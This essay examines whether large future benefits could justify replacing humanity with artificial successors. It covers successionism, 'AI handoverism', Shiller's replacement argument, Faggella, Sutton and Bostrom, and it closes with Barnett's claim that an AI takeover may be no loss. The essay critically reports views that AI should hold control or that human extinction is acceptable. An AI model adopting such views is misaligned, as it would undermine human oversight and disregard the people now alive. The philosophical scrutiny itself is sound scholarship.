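# Whether Long-Term Benefits Can Justify Replacing Existing Minds or Values

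## What replacement means and who proposes it

A replacement is a change after which different minds, or minds with different values, hold the resources and make the decisions that would otherwise have stayed with existing people. Whoever takes over is the successor, which may be biological (such as genetically altered descendants) or artificial. Some philosophers and technologists argue that humanity should permit a replacement, or even work towards one, if it would make the long-run future much better. Successionism is the view that humanity should, or at least may, hand the future to artificial successors. The dispute is over whether a very large benefit to beings who do not yet exist could ever justify losses to people who do.

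In September 2025, a researcher at one of the major AI companies told the journalist Sigal Samuel that it would be okay if humans did not survive at all. They were having drinks in New York after an event they had both attended. He reasoned that AI systems learn from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel published the remark in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) without naming him, having agreed to name only the event's keynote speakers.

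His remark describes an outcome in which AI systems exist and humans do not. As Samuel reports it, he did not say how humans would disappear, which greatly affects how morally bad the replacement would be.

### The forms of replacement

The crudest form of replacement is to kill people and put something else in their place. Those killed lose the years they would have had, and the successor benefits directly from their deaths.

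Humanity could be replaced without anyone dying early if people stopped having children. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), the philosopher Émile P. Torres describes a scenario in which computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines and *Homo sapiens* then dwindles until no one is left. The people alive at the start might still miss out on children they wanted and on having younger people to look after them in old age. If a government enforced the halt, they would also lose the freedom to have children, which most people care about very much.

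Humans might also gradually turn into something else. Torres imagines people who alter their genes over one or two generations, connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing, after which the last unaltered humans die out. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a digital version. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that humans could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. A year earlier, he told The New Yorker that in the "full-on-crazy version" people upload their brains to the cloud, and that he would love that. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the original or only a good copy. If it is only a copy, then a transformation that destroys the original brain kills the person and substitutes someone else, even if the person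 volunteered.

Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people who hope for this kind of transformation reject successionism. They want posthumans (beings with capacities far beyond those of any present human) to be extensions of themselves, whereas successionists would let newly built machines replace humans entirely. Torres also distinguishes a "replacement view", on which ordinary humans should give way to posthumans, from a "coexistence view", on which both would live alongside each other. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources, so they would soon die out. That follows only if posthumans keep only what is useful to them, and people today keep many things that are useful to no one.

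Humans could also survive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide anything important. Elon Musk has said that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines AI handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then decide humanity's direction.

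The remaining form of replacement leaves the same minds in place and changes what they want. If the members of a monastery came, over forty years, to run it as a hotel, its founders would hardly say that their project had survived, even though nobody had been evicted and no outsider had taken over. Value drift is the general name for change in the values that guide a civilisation, whether or not anyone chose it. It is easy to overlook as a kind of replacement because the same minds are still there.

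An argument for one of these forms of replacement does not automatically support another. Showing that digital minds would make better use of the planet's resources, for example, does not establish how many people would die in the transition. That number ranges from about eight billion if everyone is killed to none if values drift. Much of the public debate calls all of these forms "extinction", a term that has its own problems.

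### Terminal and final extinction

Torres distinguishes two meanings of "human extinction." Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successor.

If machines kill all humans and carry on by themselves, this is terminal extinction without final extinction. The same is true if the last generation has no children and leaves the Earth to artificial minds. Gradual transformation becomes terminal extinction only if the unaltered humans disappear. Loss of control and change of values are neither kind of extinction, because humans still exist.

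Torres adds another category, normative extinction, in which humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's example is a successor AI that kills everyone and then makes only paperclips. Another example would be a population of intelligent machines with no conscious experience, for those who think nothing can have value unless someone experiences it.

Two people who both say they oppose human extinction can therefore want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, notes that many futurists count any successors of ours as "human", including entirely non-biological ones, sometimes on the condition that their moral status is comparable to ours. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish in the near future without human extinction occurring. *'Humanity'*, a paper about the term, finds no clear agreement among academic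 philosophers on what it means either.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Torres goes further and concludes that the main push for such statements comes from people who care about final and normative extinction but not terminal extinction. The word "extinction" is ambiguous, but this claim about motives is harder to support, because the statement does not define the word and Torres, who opposes these futurist movements, grants that not every signatory belongs to them.

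### From *Mind Children* to the Worthy Successor symposium

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out an early and unusually frank version of successionism in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a "postbiological" world in which self-improving machines, humanity's "artificial progeny", have replaced the human race. In a passage that Torres quotes, Moravec "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has at most a hundred years left, and he suggests ways to hasten the change.

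The idea reached a wider public through an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relies on a New York Times report, places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday celebration, at a Napa Valley resort in 2015. The two disagreed about the danger that intelligent machines posed to humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human, according to *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). The story is often retold, but its details are uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, and by Fortune's account (2023) the friendship finally ended when Musk hired the scientist Ilya Sutskever away from Google for OpenAI. The line that writers most often quote for Page's position,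 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of it in *Life 3.0* (2017).

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller defended the idea in the journal *Bioethics*, with what he called a speculative argument for replacing our species with artificial creatures that have better lives. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that advocates developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

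The balcony conversation came after a symposium called Worthy Successor, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, uses the phrase for an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to take our place. He thinks something other than humans might take consciousness further than we can. Samuel saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. The attendees did not all agree. Some were transhumanists, who want technology to improve the human species and hope some version of the species will continue. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool.

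In May 2026, Samuel concluded in Vox that successionism "is not a fringe view". She cites the attendees of an invitation-only event and the investors who have been friendly to effective accelerationism. This evidence shows that the view has reached some influential people, but not how many of them hold it. Faggella himself told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

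### Wanting, accepting and predicting

A person's attitude to replacement also matters. Moravec wanted it and proposed to help. Faggella does too, provided the successor is worthy, and Page did too, if Tegmark reported him fairly.

Others would not bring about replacement but say they could live with it. The balcony researcher is one, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, appears to be another. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That is a reason not to mind what the successors are made of,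 but not a reason to deny the people alive at the time a claim against being killed. The comparison to children does not supply one either, because parents who would never want an off button for their children still expect the law to protect them from those children.

Other people expect humans to lose their place but do not want it to happen. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who foresees permanent rule by an AI he hopes will be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could stop its arrival. He feared a worse outcome, that everyone might die. His forecast is not a moral claim, so it needs no moral defence. But he is helping to build what he forecasts, and whether that is justified depends heavily on his premise that nobody can stop it.

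Sorting people into these groups is often difficult. In October 2026 Musk, who took the pro-human side in the quarrel with Page, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, took this as a wish to replace humanity. Musk called the outcome a success but did not specify whether humans would still exist.

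A larger dispute broke out the following month. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he held such a view. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Williams does not believe him, and argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from his essays and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

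In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi considers Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. But thezvi thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwelcome and have no better plan, so they may end up with one without endorsing it. If that is right, asking what the leaders want will not tell us much about whether a handover will happen.

There is also no good count of how common any of these attitudes are. Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay, and supporting a handover is much milder than supporting extinction.

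### Five terms from moral philosophy

**Expected value** is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a raffle ticket costs £2 and has a one in a hundred chance of winning £150. The expected winnings are 0.01 × £150 = £1.50, so the buyer loses 50p on average. If the prize were £1,000, the expected winnings would be £10, well above the ticket's price, even though the buyer would still win nothing 99 times in 100. Arguments for replacement tend to resemble the £1,000 ticket, except that the possible benefit is far larger and its probability is unknown.

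**Longtermism** is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one, in decisions today. For example, if a town council can fund either a playground or a flood wall that will last three hundred years, a longtermist councillor counts the residents of the 2200s as well as the present ones, who are far fewer. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known thought experiment behind the view. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because extinction also prevents all the lives that would have come afterwards.

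On the **total view**, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, regardless of who has it. If two parents and their two children each have a life worth 10, their total is 40. Having a third child might strain the household, lowering each of their lives to 9 and giving the new child a life worth 9 too. The total would then be 45, so the total view ranks the larger family higher, even though the original four are worse off. If machines can have welfare, theirs counts equally in the total. The view only ranks outcomes, so what people may do to bring about the better one depends on a separate theory of right action.

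A **person-affecting view** holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the same family, a third child would leave four people one point worse off each. If the parents stop at two, no third child exists to miss out, so on the usual version of the view they have made nobody worse off. Some philosophers think that a good life benefits the person who comes into existence, which brings them closer to the total view. The same disagreement applies to human extinction. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process with its deaths and suffering, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Someone with a person-affecting view can object strongly to the process but find nothing bad in the state, since nobody is left for it to be bad for.

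The **non-identity problem** is the puzzle that a choice that determines who will exist seems to harm nobody, even when it leads to worse lives. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that would give any child she conceives now lifelong migraines. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. She does not wait, and her child has migraines but a life well worth living. He cannot say that waiting would have been better for him, because he would never have been born. Most people still think she should have waited. Replacement raises the same puzzle for a whole civilisation. Successors who exist only because of the replacement could not say that it had harmed them, even if waiting a little longer would have produced other successors with far better lives.

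## Setting out the case for replacement and its premises

Arguments for replacing humanity mix predictions about technology with claims about what people owe to one another, so someone who rejects the conclusion may struggle to say which part is wrong. Writing the argument as numbered premises helps, because anyone who denies the conclusion then has to deny at least one of them. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) suits this approach because it is short and its assumptions are unusually explicit. Its argument goes roughly as follows.

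1. (Minds) We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish.
2. (Vices) It will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices and frailties, so these minds could have significantly better lives than ours.
3. (Resources) Resources are finite, and those that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives more efficiently.
4. (Cost) Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
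5. (Beneficence) If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Therefore, once we can build such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and give them the resources.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He labels only Minds and Vices as assumptions. He defends Beneficence at length and brings up Resources and Cost more briefly when he states the thesis.

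Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". Humans would die out because one generation had artificial children instead of human ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He does not want anyone to commit suicide or to force extinction on people who object (arguments for killing people to make room are a separate matter). He also leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to carry on, since people may have a right to decide what kind of children to have.

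These limits seem unlikely to produce an extinction. Suppose 99 per cent of people stop having human children, while the other 1 per cent, about 80 million people, and their descendants have three per couple. This group grows by half each generation and passes eight billion within twelve generations. Voluntary extinction requires everyone to agree and to keep agreeing. Without lasting unanimous agreement, the argument supports at most a world in which most people choose artificial children.

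### What we could build

Shiller thinks we could copy traits including consciousness, emotion, artistic and religious insight, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. He admits that consciousness is the controversial one and argues for it only briefly. Neurons seem to control everything we do, so a machine whose parts did the same job would behave as we do. We already credit animals with experiences when their behaviour and the processes behind it resemble ours, and he thinks we should treat machines the same way. Philosophers still dispute whether doing the same job as neurons is enough for consciousness.

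Even if we can give machines a trait, we might not. *Should The Future Be Human?* lists things an AI successor should have and points out that some could easily be missing. An AI that cared only about paperclips would still study physics, because physics would help it make more of them, but some goals may give an AI no such reason to pursue art or music. Very capable machines could therefore exist without meeting Shiller's conditions. This does not refute his thesis, which applies only to creatures with significantly better lives than ours.

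Shiller defends Vices by arguing that evolution selected traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy. As a result, humans age, want things they cannot have and treat each other cruelly. He thinks these are faults of our species, not of intelligence itself, so we need not pass them on. That is easier to believe of a mind designed from scratch than of one trained on human writing. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton notes that today's AI learns from human data, but he expects later systems to learn from their own experience. This would remove one source of human vices but might also give designers less control over what the systems become.

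The philosopher Maurizio Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, argues that it is morally wrong to program an artificial person with goals or moral principles we have chosen, because this takes away its chance to choose its own life. He thinks educating it is acceptable, since it could later reject what it had learned. If he is right, we would have no right to make the loyal, deeply caring successors that Shiller describes, even if we could. However, whoever builds a mind has to give it some starting character, and human children do not choose theirs either. The objection therefore seems much stronger against fixing a character permanently than against starting with a kind one.

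### From not harming to benefiting

Shiller argues for Beneficence from a more widely accepted principle. His Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids us to make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will exist. He gives the example of climate change. Because of the non-identity problem, its future victims may be unable to say that our policies made them worse off, but most of us still think it is wrong to keep polluting for our own gain.

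The Future Beneficence Principle is the fifth premise above. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts the Nonmaleficence Principle should also accept this one, because the two don't differ in any important way. One might reply that polluters do something to future people, whereas those who refuse to sacrifice only allow future people to have less. Shiller doubts this distinction. He suspects it seems plausible mainly because we confuse it with the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions.

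One might also reply that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. Shiller answers that when our choices determine who exists, they hardly ever raise or lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose one population or another, so forbidding us to choose the worse-off one is the same as requiring us to choose the better-off one.

This last step fails if we owe future people a decent life rather than the best possible one. Suppose we can give future people lives worth 10, 60 or 95, where 10 is miserable and 60 is good. Someone who believes in a threshold at 50 will condemn choosing 10, but will not insist on 95 over 60. They can accept a duty not to wreck the future without accepting a duty to perfect it, and they don't need a distinction between doing and allowing. But their view also permits us to pollute for fun if that only lowers future lives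 from 95 to 60, which many people would still call wrong. So a threshold keeps only part of the Nonmaleficence Principle's appeal.

Shiller's second argument is that benefits to future people must have some weight. Almost every policy that affects the far future does some good and some harm there, so if we had to avoid the harm and the good counted for nothing, we could hardly do anything. This is right, but Shiller needs a stronger conclusion, because a benefit can be large enough to excuse the harm that comes with it and still not be something we ought to make sacrifices for. For example, a surgeon may cut someone open because the operation will do more good than harm, but it doesn't follow that the surgeon should give up evenings and weekends to operate on everyone who would benefit.

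### Better children, or no human children

Shiller also appeals to Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence. As Shiller quotes it, the principle is that people should select the child who is expected to have the best life "of the possible children [we] could have". Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as avoiding traits that would make a child's life worse. Shiller extends the principle to machines, arguing that parents should have an artificial child if it would have a better life than any human child, and that it does not matter that the child is made of silicon. Balistreri agrees that the principle implies this, and reports that the philosopher John Danaher has drawn the same conclusion.

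But the principle applies to people who have decided to have a child and are choosing which one. A couple choosing between two embryos will have a human child either way. If every couple chose an artificial child, there would soon be no humans, even though nobody had compared a world with humans to a world without them. Comparing those worlds requires a separate argument.

Balistreri also notes that having an artificial child does not stop anyone from having a human one. Parents who can have both do not need to choose. The principle therefore leads to extinction only when combined with the Resources premise, under which the two kinds of children compete.

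Shiller defends the Resources premise by arguing that human bodies need food, farmland and space, while machines that needed no organic material could do far more with the same planet. Shiller leaves open why we owe anything to future generations: we may have reason to create as many happy people as possible, or only to make sure that whoever exists is well off. Efficiency mainly allows more lives, so it matters a lot on the first account and much less on the second. In practice, the premise therefore relies on something like the total view, on which it is better to have more good lives.

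*Eigenism* (2026) tries to block the argument here. It accepts that utilitarian logic implies we should replace ourselves if the resources for one human life could support many contented digital minds. But it argues that well-being has moral weight only if it is connected to others, so trillions of generic AIs would have to share the moral weight of whatever they had in common. This may work against a planet full of near-copies, but it is less effective against Shiller, who expects his creatures to differ from each other more than humans do.

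Balistreri has two objections to procreative beneficence itself. One is that it leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a much smaller one whose lives are very good. This objection is weak, because Savulescu words the principle as a comparison between one possible child and another, without adding up lives. The better objection is that the principle demands too much, since parents' own interests matter too. Balistreri prefers a principle of parental responsibility, on which parents should try to give their child a good life but need not have the child with the best life. Human children can have good lives, so there is no need to replace them.

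He then worries that this may stop being true. If machines took the important jobs and offices, humans might no longer be able to live well, and would-be parents could again have reason to prefer a machine. But this would happen only if people built many such machines and gave them that much power, and that risk is at least as good a reason not to do so.

### What counts as a low cost

Beneficence applies only if the cost to us is "comparatively" low, and the word can mean two very different things.

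The condition could mean that the loss to existing people must be low compared with the benefit. Suppose eight billion people each lose 20 units of well-being, or 160 billion in total, and their successors gain 100 trillion. The loss is then 0.16 per cent of the gain. Even if everyone lost five times as much, it would still be under 1 per cent. On this reading, the condition protects existing people from modest schemes but not from grand ones, even though anyone who wanted protection would want it more against the grand ones.

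Shiller seems to mean something stricter, because he says humans would have to be able to die out "in relative comfort". On that reading, the requirement depends on how the last humans would live, not on the size of the gain. He thinks they need not be lonely or despairing, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

Balistreri gives some reasons to doubt this. A human baby needs its parents for years and becomes attached to them, whereas a machine that could look after itself from the start might see its makers as strangers, and they might not understand its behaviour. He suggests building machines that grow up slowly in a family, which could help. Even so, many people want a child of their own, and he notes that they tend to prefer a genetic child to one conceived with a donor's egg or sperm. Someone who wanted a human child and didn't have one has lost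 something, even if a machine is good company.

Not everyone feels this way. In the comments on the essay *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one reader wrote that he felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a posthuman AI civilisation. Another reader asked him whether he would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot. He replied that he did not plan to have children and would rather work on other things, including robots. He might really lose little from replacement, but Shiller's argument requires this to be true of people in general.

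### Three objections and three ways out

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections make our lives better, because achievement requires difficulty. He accepts that it does, but thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that becoming solvent will mean more to them. If some limits are good for a creature, we can build them in, and he allows for artificial creatures that die, gamble, or look for love and mostly fail to find it. This is a good reply if Minds is true, though it would be strange to deliberately give a creature a harmful trait, such as a gambling problem, for its own benefit.

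Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that human bodies are hard to fix because they weren't designed to be fixed, and that our faults come from tangled interactions between genes and environment. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. His claim about repair is a forecast that AI will be easier to develop than human enhancement, and he offers little evidence for it beyond AI's faster progress. His claim about food and space restates Resources.

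The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, like gorillas and blue whales. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary more than we do, for the same resources. He adds that humans have been terrible for other species, and that a large artificial population might use only some of the planet and return the rest to nature. He also argues that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety, and that if a few humans were needed, a token number would be enough. The reply about nature is hard to reconcile with a footnote in which he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures. If artificial creatures would do more good with all of the land, there would be no reason to return any of it to nature.

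He then gives sceptics three ways to avoid the conclusion. The first is to deny that artificial minds are possible, or that we could ever know we had made one. He finds this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing, but warns that it doesn't answer the moral question and that a better science of mind could remove the doubt. The second is to say that humans have some value that nothing else could supply. He thinks it is hard to say what this value would be, and that picking naturalness would be ad hoc. The third is to hold that we owe future generations little, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

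This list omits the most comfortable way to reject the argument. Someone can believe that we owe future generations a great deal, including a habitable planet and a decent life, without believing that we owe the future the best possible inhabitants. A sceptic can also deny Cost and say that the end of humanity would be a serious loss to many of the people who lived through it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes another option, from a 2010 paper by Bryson, which is that we should not create machines to which we would owe anything, because they would take resources from those who already have a claim on us. This puts existing claims ahead of the benefits of creating new claimants, so it also amounts to rejecting Beneficence in Shiller's form.

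Shiller adds that his paper can be read as a reductio, an argument that derives an unacceptable conclusion from some assumptions to show that one of them is false. The five premises together entail the conclusion, so nobody can consistently be more confident that all five are true than that the conclusion is true. If you are 90 per cent sure of each premise, your doubts add up to 50 percentage points, and you should be at least 50 per cent sure that we ought to replace ourselves. If you are only 5 per cent sure of that, your doubts about the premises must add up to at least 95 points, an average of 19 each. Disliking the conclusion is a good reason to look for reasons to doubt the premises.

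### Faggella's flame

Dan Faggella, who organised the Worthy Successor symposium, compares consciousness to a flame that humanity only carries. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he told the Wall Street Journal that "opposable thumbs" would not be the eternal home of all moral value. His argument seems to be that consciousness and what it may become are what matter, that AI could take them further than we can, and that we should therefore build such an AI and let it take over.

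The point about thumbs is hard to dispute. If a machine could suffer, its suffering would matter. But a candle keeps burning after it lights another, so the image doesn't explain why humanity has to end. To support that conclusion, Faggella needs either a premise like Resources or a reason why the new minds should be in charge.

We would gladly let his worthy successor determine the future of life, according to an article about a symposium he held, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. *Alignment and succession* separates "control successionism", the view that humans should not steer the future, from "experiential successionism", the view that a universe with only AI experience could be as good as ours or better. One can accept that AI experience could be valuable and still want humans to make the decisions, just as we don't let children run the household even though they are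 conscious and their interests count.

Faggella also uses the term "potentia" for what we should help to grow, and readers disagree about what it means. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads it as something like the spark of life, and understands Faggella to say that we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, who says he cannot speak for Faggella, reads it as life becoming more complex in a way that respects individual humans. He thinks Faggella is questioning whether humans must be in charge, but not assuming that AIs will replace them. If the commenter is right, Faggella's argument might forbid replacement rather than support it.

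*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) places Faggella among the more nuanced successionists. Some of them explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but the paper notes that their position still allows for replacing humanity. That seems fair, since Faggella's invitation to the mansion event said it was about "posthuman transition" and not about AI that serves forever as a tool.

*If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast with the astronomer Martin Rees, makes stepping aside conditional on our successors being conscious. Its summary describes the true tragedy as squandering the chance to seed a more diverse future, rather than losing our species. Futurism objects that successionists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that conscious beings matter. One can value consciousness without caring what form it takes, so these positions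 don't quite contradict each other. But anyone who values consciousness has to count the eight billion conscious humans already here.

### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton's argument begins as a forecast. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set it out in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
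2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

So power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps. The first is less decisive than it looks, because governments can agree to restrict one dangerous thing without agreeing on how to run the world. They phased out most of the gases that destroy the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else.

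Even if the forecast is right, it does not follow that we should welcome the outcome. In the abstract of his talk, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". This inference needs another premise, that whatever is inevitable is good. But earthquakes are inevitable and not good, and the fact that everyone now alive will die is no reason to embrace anyone's death or hasten it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* considers the same objection to arguments from evolution, that the evolutionary record shows what has happened but not what should happen.

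Inevitability matters in one way. If nobody can prevent something, nobody has a duty to prevent it, and we should spend our effort on making it go as well as possible. But Sutton himself says there could be good and bad successions. If our choices affect which kind we get, that part is not inevitable, and we need a standard for choosing, which a forecast cannot supply. The laboratory employee Teslo quotes seemed to her to speak as if someone else had already decided the matter, although he has a part in the decision.

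Sutton has moral reasons as well. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a great success for science, and he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer. Sutton also describes a cosmic sequence in which stars gave rise to planets, planets to life, and life to designed machines, and he thinks we should be proud of the latest stage. But a stage is not better just because it comes later, since by that reasoning we would also have to welcome whatever wiped the machines out.

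According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. If those systems are conscious, he may well be right. But freeing them would not require humans to give them control of the government, let alone die out to make room for them.

Near the end of the interview, Sutton said we should want any change to be voluntary and not imposed on people, and he called this a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because a change is voluntary only if people could refuse it, and his four steps are meant to show that they cannot.

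## Calculating the expected gain

The case for replacement depends on a large benefit to weigh against whatever existing people would lose. If we count only Earth's resources, the benefit is limited by the land and sunlight available to better minds. It looks far larger if we also count cosmic resources (the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach).

Even a tiny chance of a benefit that large can dominate an expected-value calculation. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to 10³⁸ good lives. It adds 10³² expected lives, about 10²² times the number of people alive today. On the total view, almost any harm to those people would be tiny by comparison.

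### How many lives the stars could support

The figure of 10³⁸ comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, who wanted to know what humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, and makes three rough estimates:

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology and a planet-sized computer, a civilisation could get about 10⁴² operations per second from each star.
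3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

The whole supercluster could therefore power 10⁵⁵ operations per second, enough to run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. That is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

He also gives a figure for people who doubt that a simulated mind can be a person. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

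Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter because they are all huge. That is fair for his purpose, but the gap between 10²³ and 10³⁸ matters a lot for replacement. It makes digital minds look a million billion times better than biological humans at using the same stars, which is Shiller's Resources premise on a cosmic scale. But it favours digital minds in general, which would include uploaded humans.

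The supercluster is only a small part of what we could reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the extent of the "affectable universe", the region that a civilisation setting out from Earth could ever influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, 100 million times as many as Bostrom counted. Bostrom counted only the supercluster's stars because other civilisations might reach the more distant ones first.

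All these figures estimate how many lives the stars could support, but those lives also have to be good for the total to count as a gain. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since a civilisation advanced enough to settle the supercluster could probably make life at least minimally worth living. But it might not do so, just as we give farm animals much worse lives than we could.

The sum also depends on counting each life equally, however many others there are and whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks we could relax both conditions somewhat, but we can't relax the one about time much. If we discount future lives by 1 per cent a year, 10³⁸ lives lived 10,000 years from now together count for less than one life today. At 0.1 per cent a year, they still count for more than 10³³ present lives.

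### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Even if settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more people than have ever lived, as Bostrom's figures imply, he argues against haste because we might fail to settle it at all. He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the stars will be usable for a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of the total value, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds a hundredth of it. A delay would have to last 10 million years to cancel out that gain. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" and concludes that utilitarians should above all minimise existential risk.

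Ord's estimate in *The precipice* (2020) makes the loss from delay look even smaller. Entire galaxies move beyond our reach each year, but he puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion. At that rate, it would take about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of what we could reach.

The advice changes on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive now will live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would deprive each person of an average of perhaps 40 years of life, a loss Bostrom compares in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. But if people alive now have even a 1 per cent chance of living that long, they may have an enormous personal stake in settling space before they die of old age. They would then have to balance safety against speed.

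The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom used the phrase for the loss from delayed expansion into space, but that writers often use it for the loss from failed or flawed expansion. The difference matters when deciding who should settle the stars, because an expansion led by someone other than humans might not be a failure.

### Barnett's objection

Bostrom's argument is often used to support slowing down AI. If an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe, then making one even slightly less likely would be worth a long delay. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thinks people who use the argument this way confuse existential risk with the risk that another form of life replaces us. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to use the stars, whereas AIs that took over would probably build a civilisation of their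 own and could use them. On the total view, the loss from an AI takeover is the difference in value between the human future and the AI one, and Barnett sees no strong reason to think the human one is better.

Unaligned AIs (those that do not share human preferences) might create less value if they were not conscious. Barnett doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy getting them, much as some people enjoy a new luxury watch. He also expects AIs that learn from human data to have goals more like ours than the paperclip example suggests.

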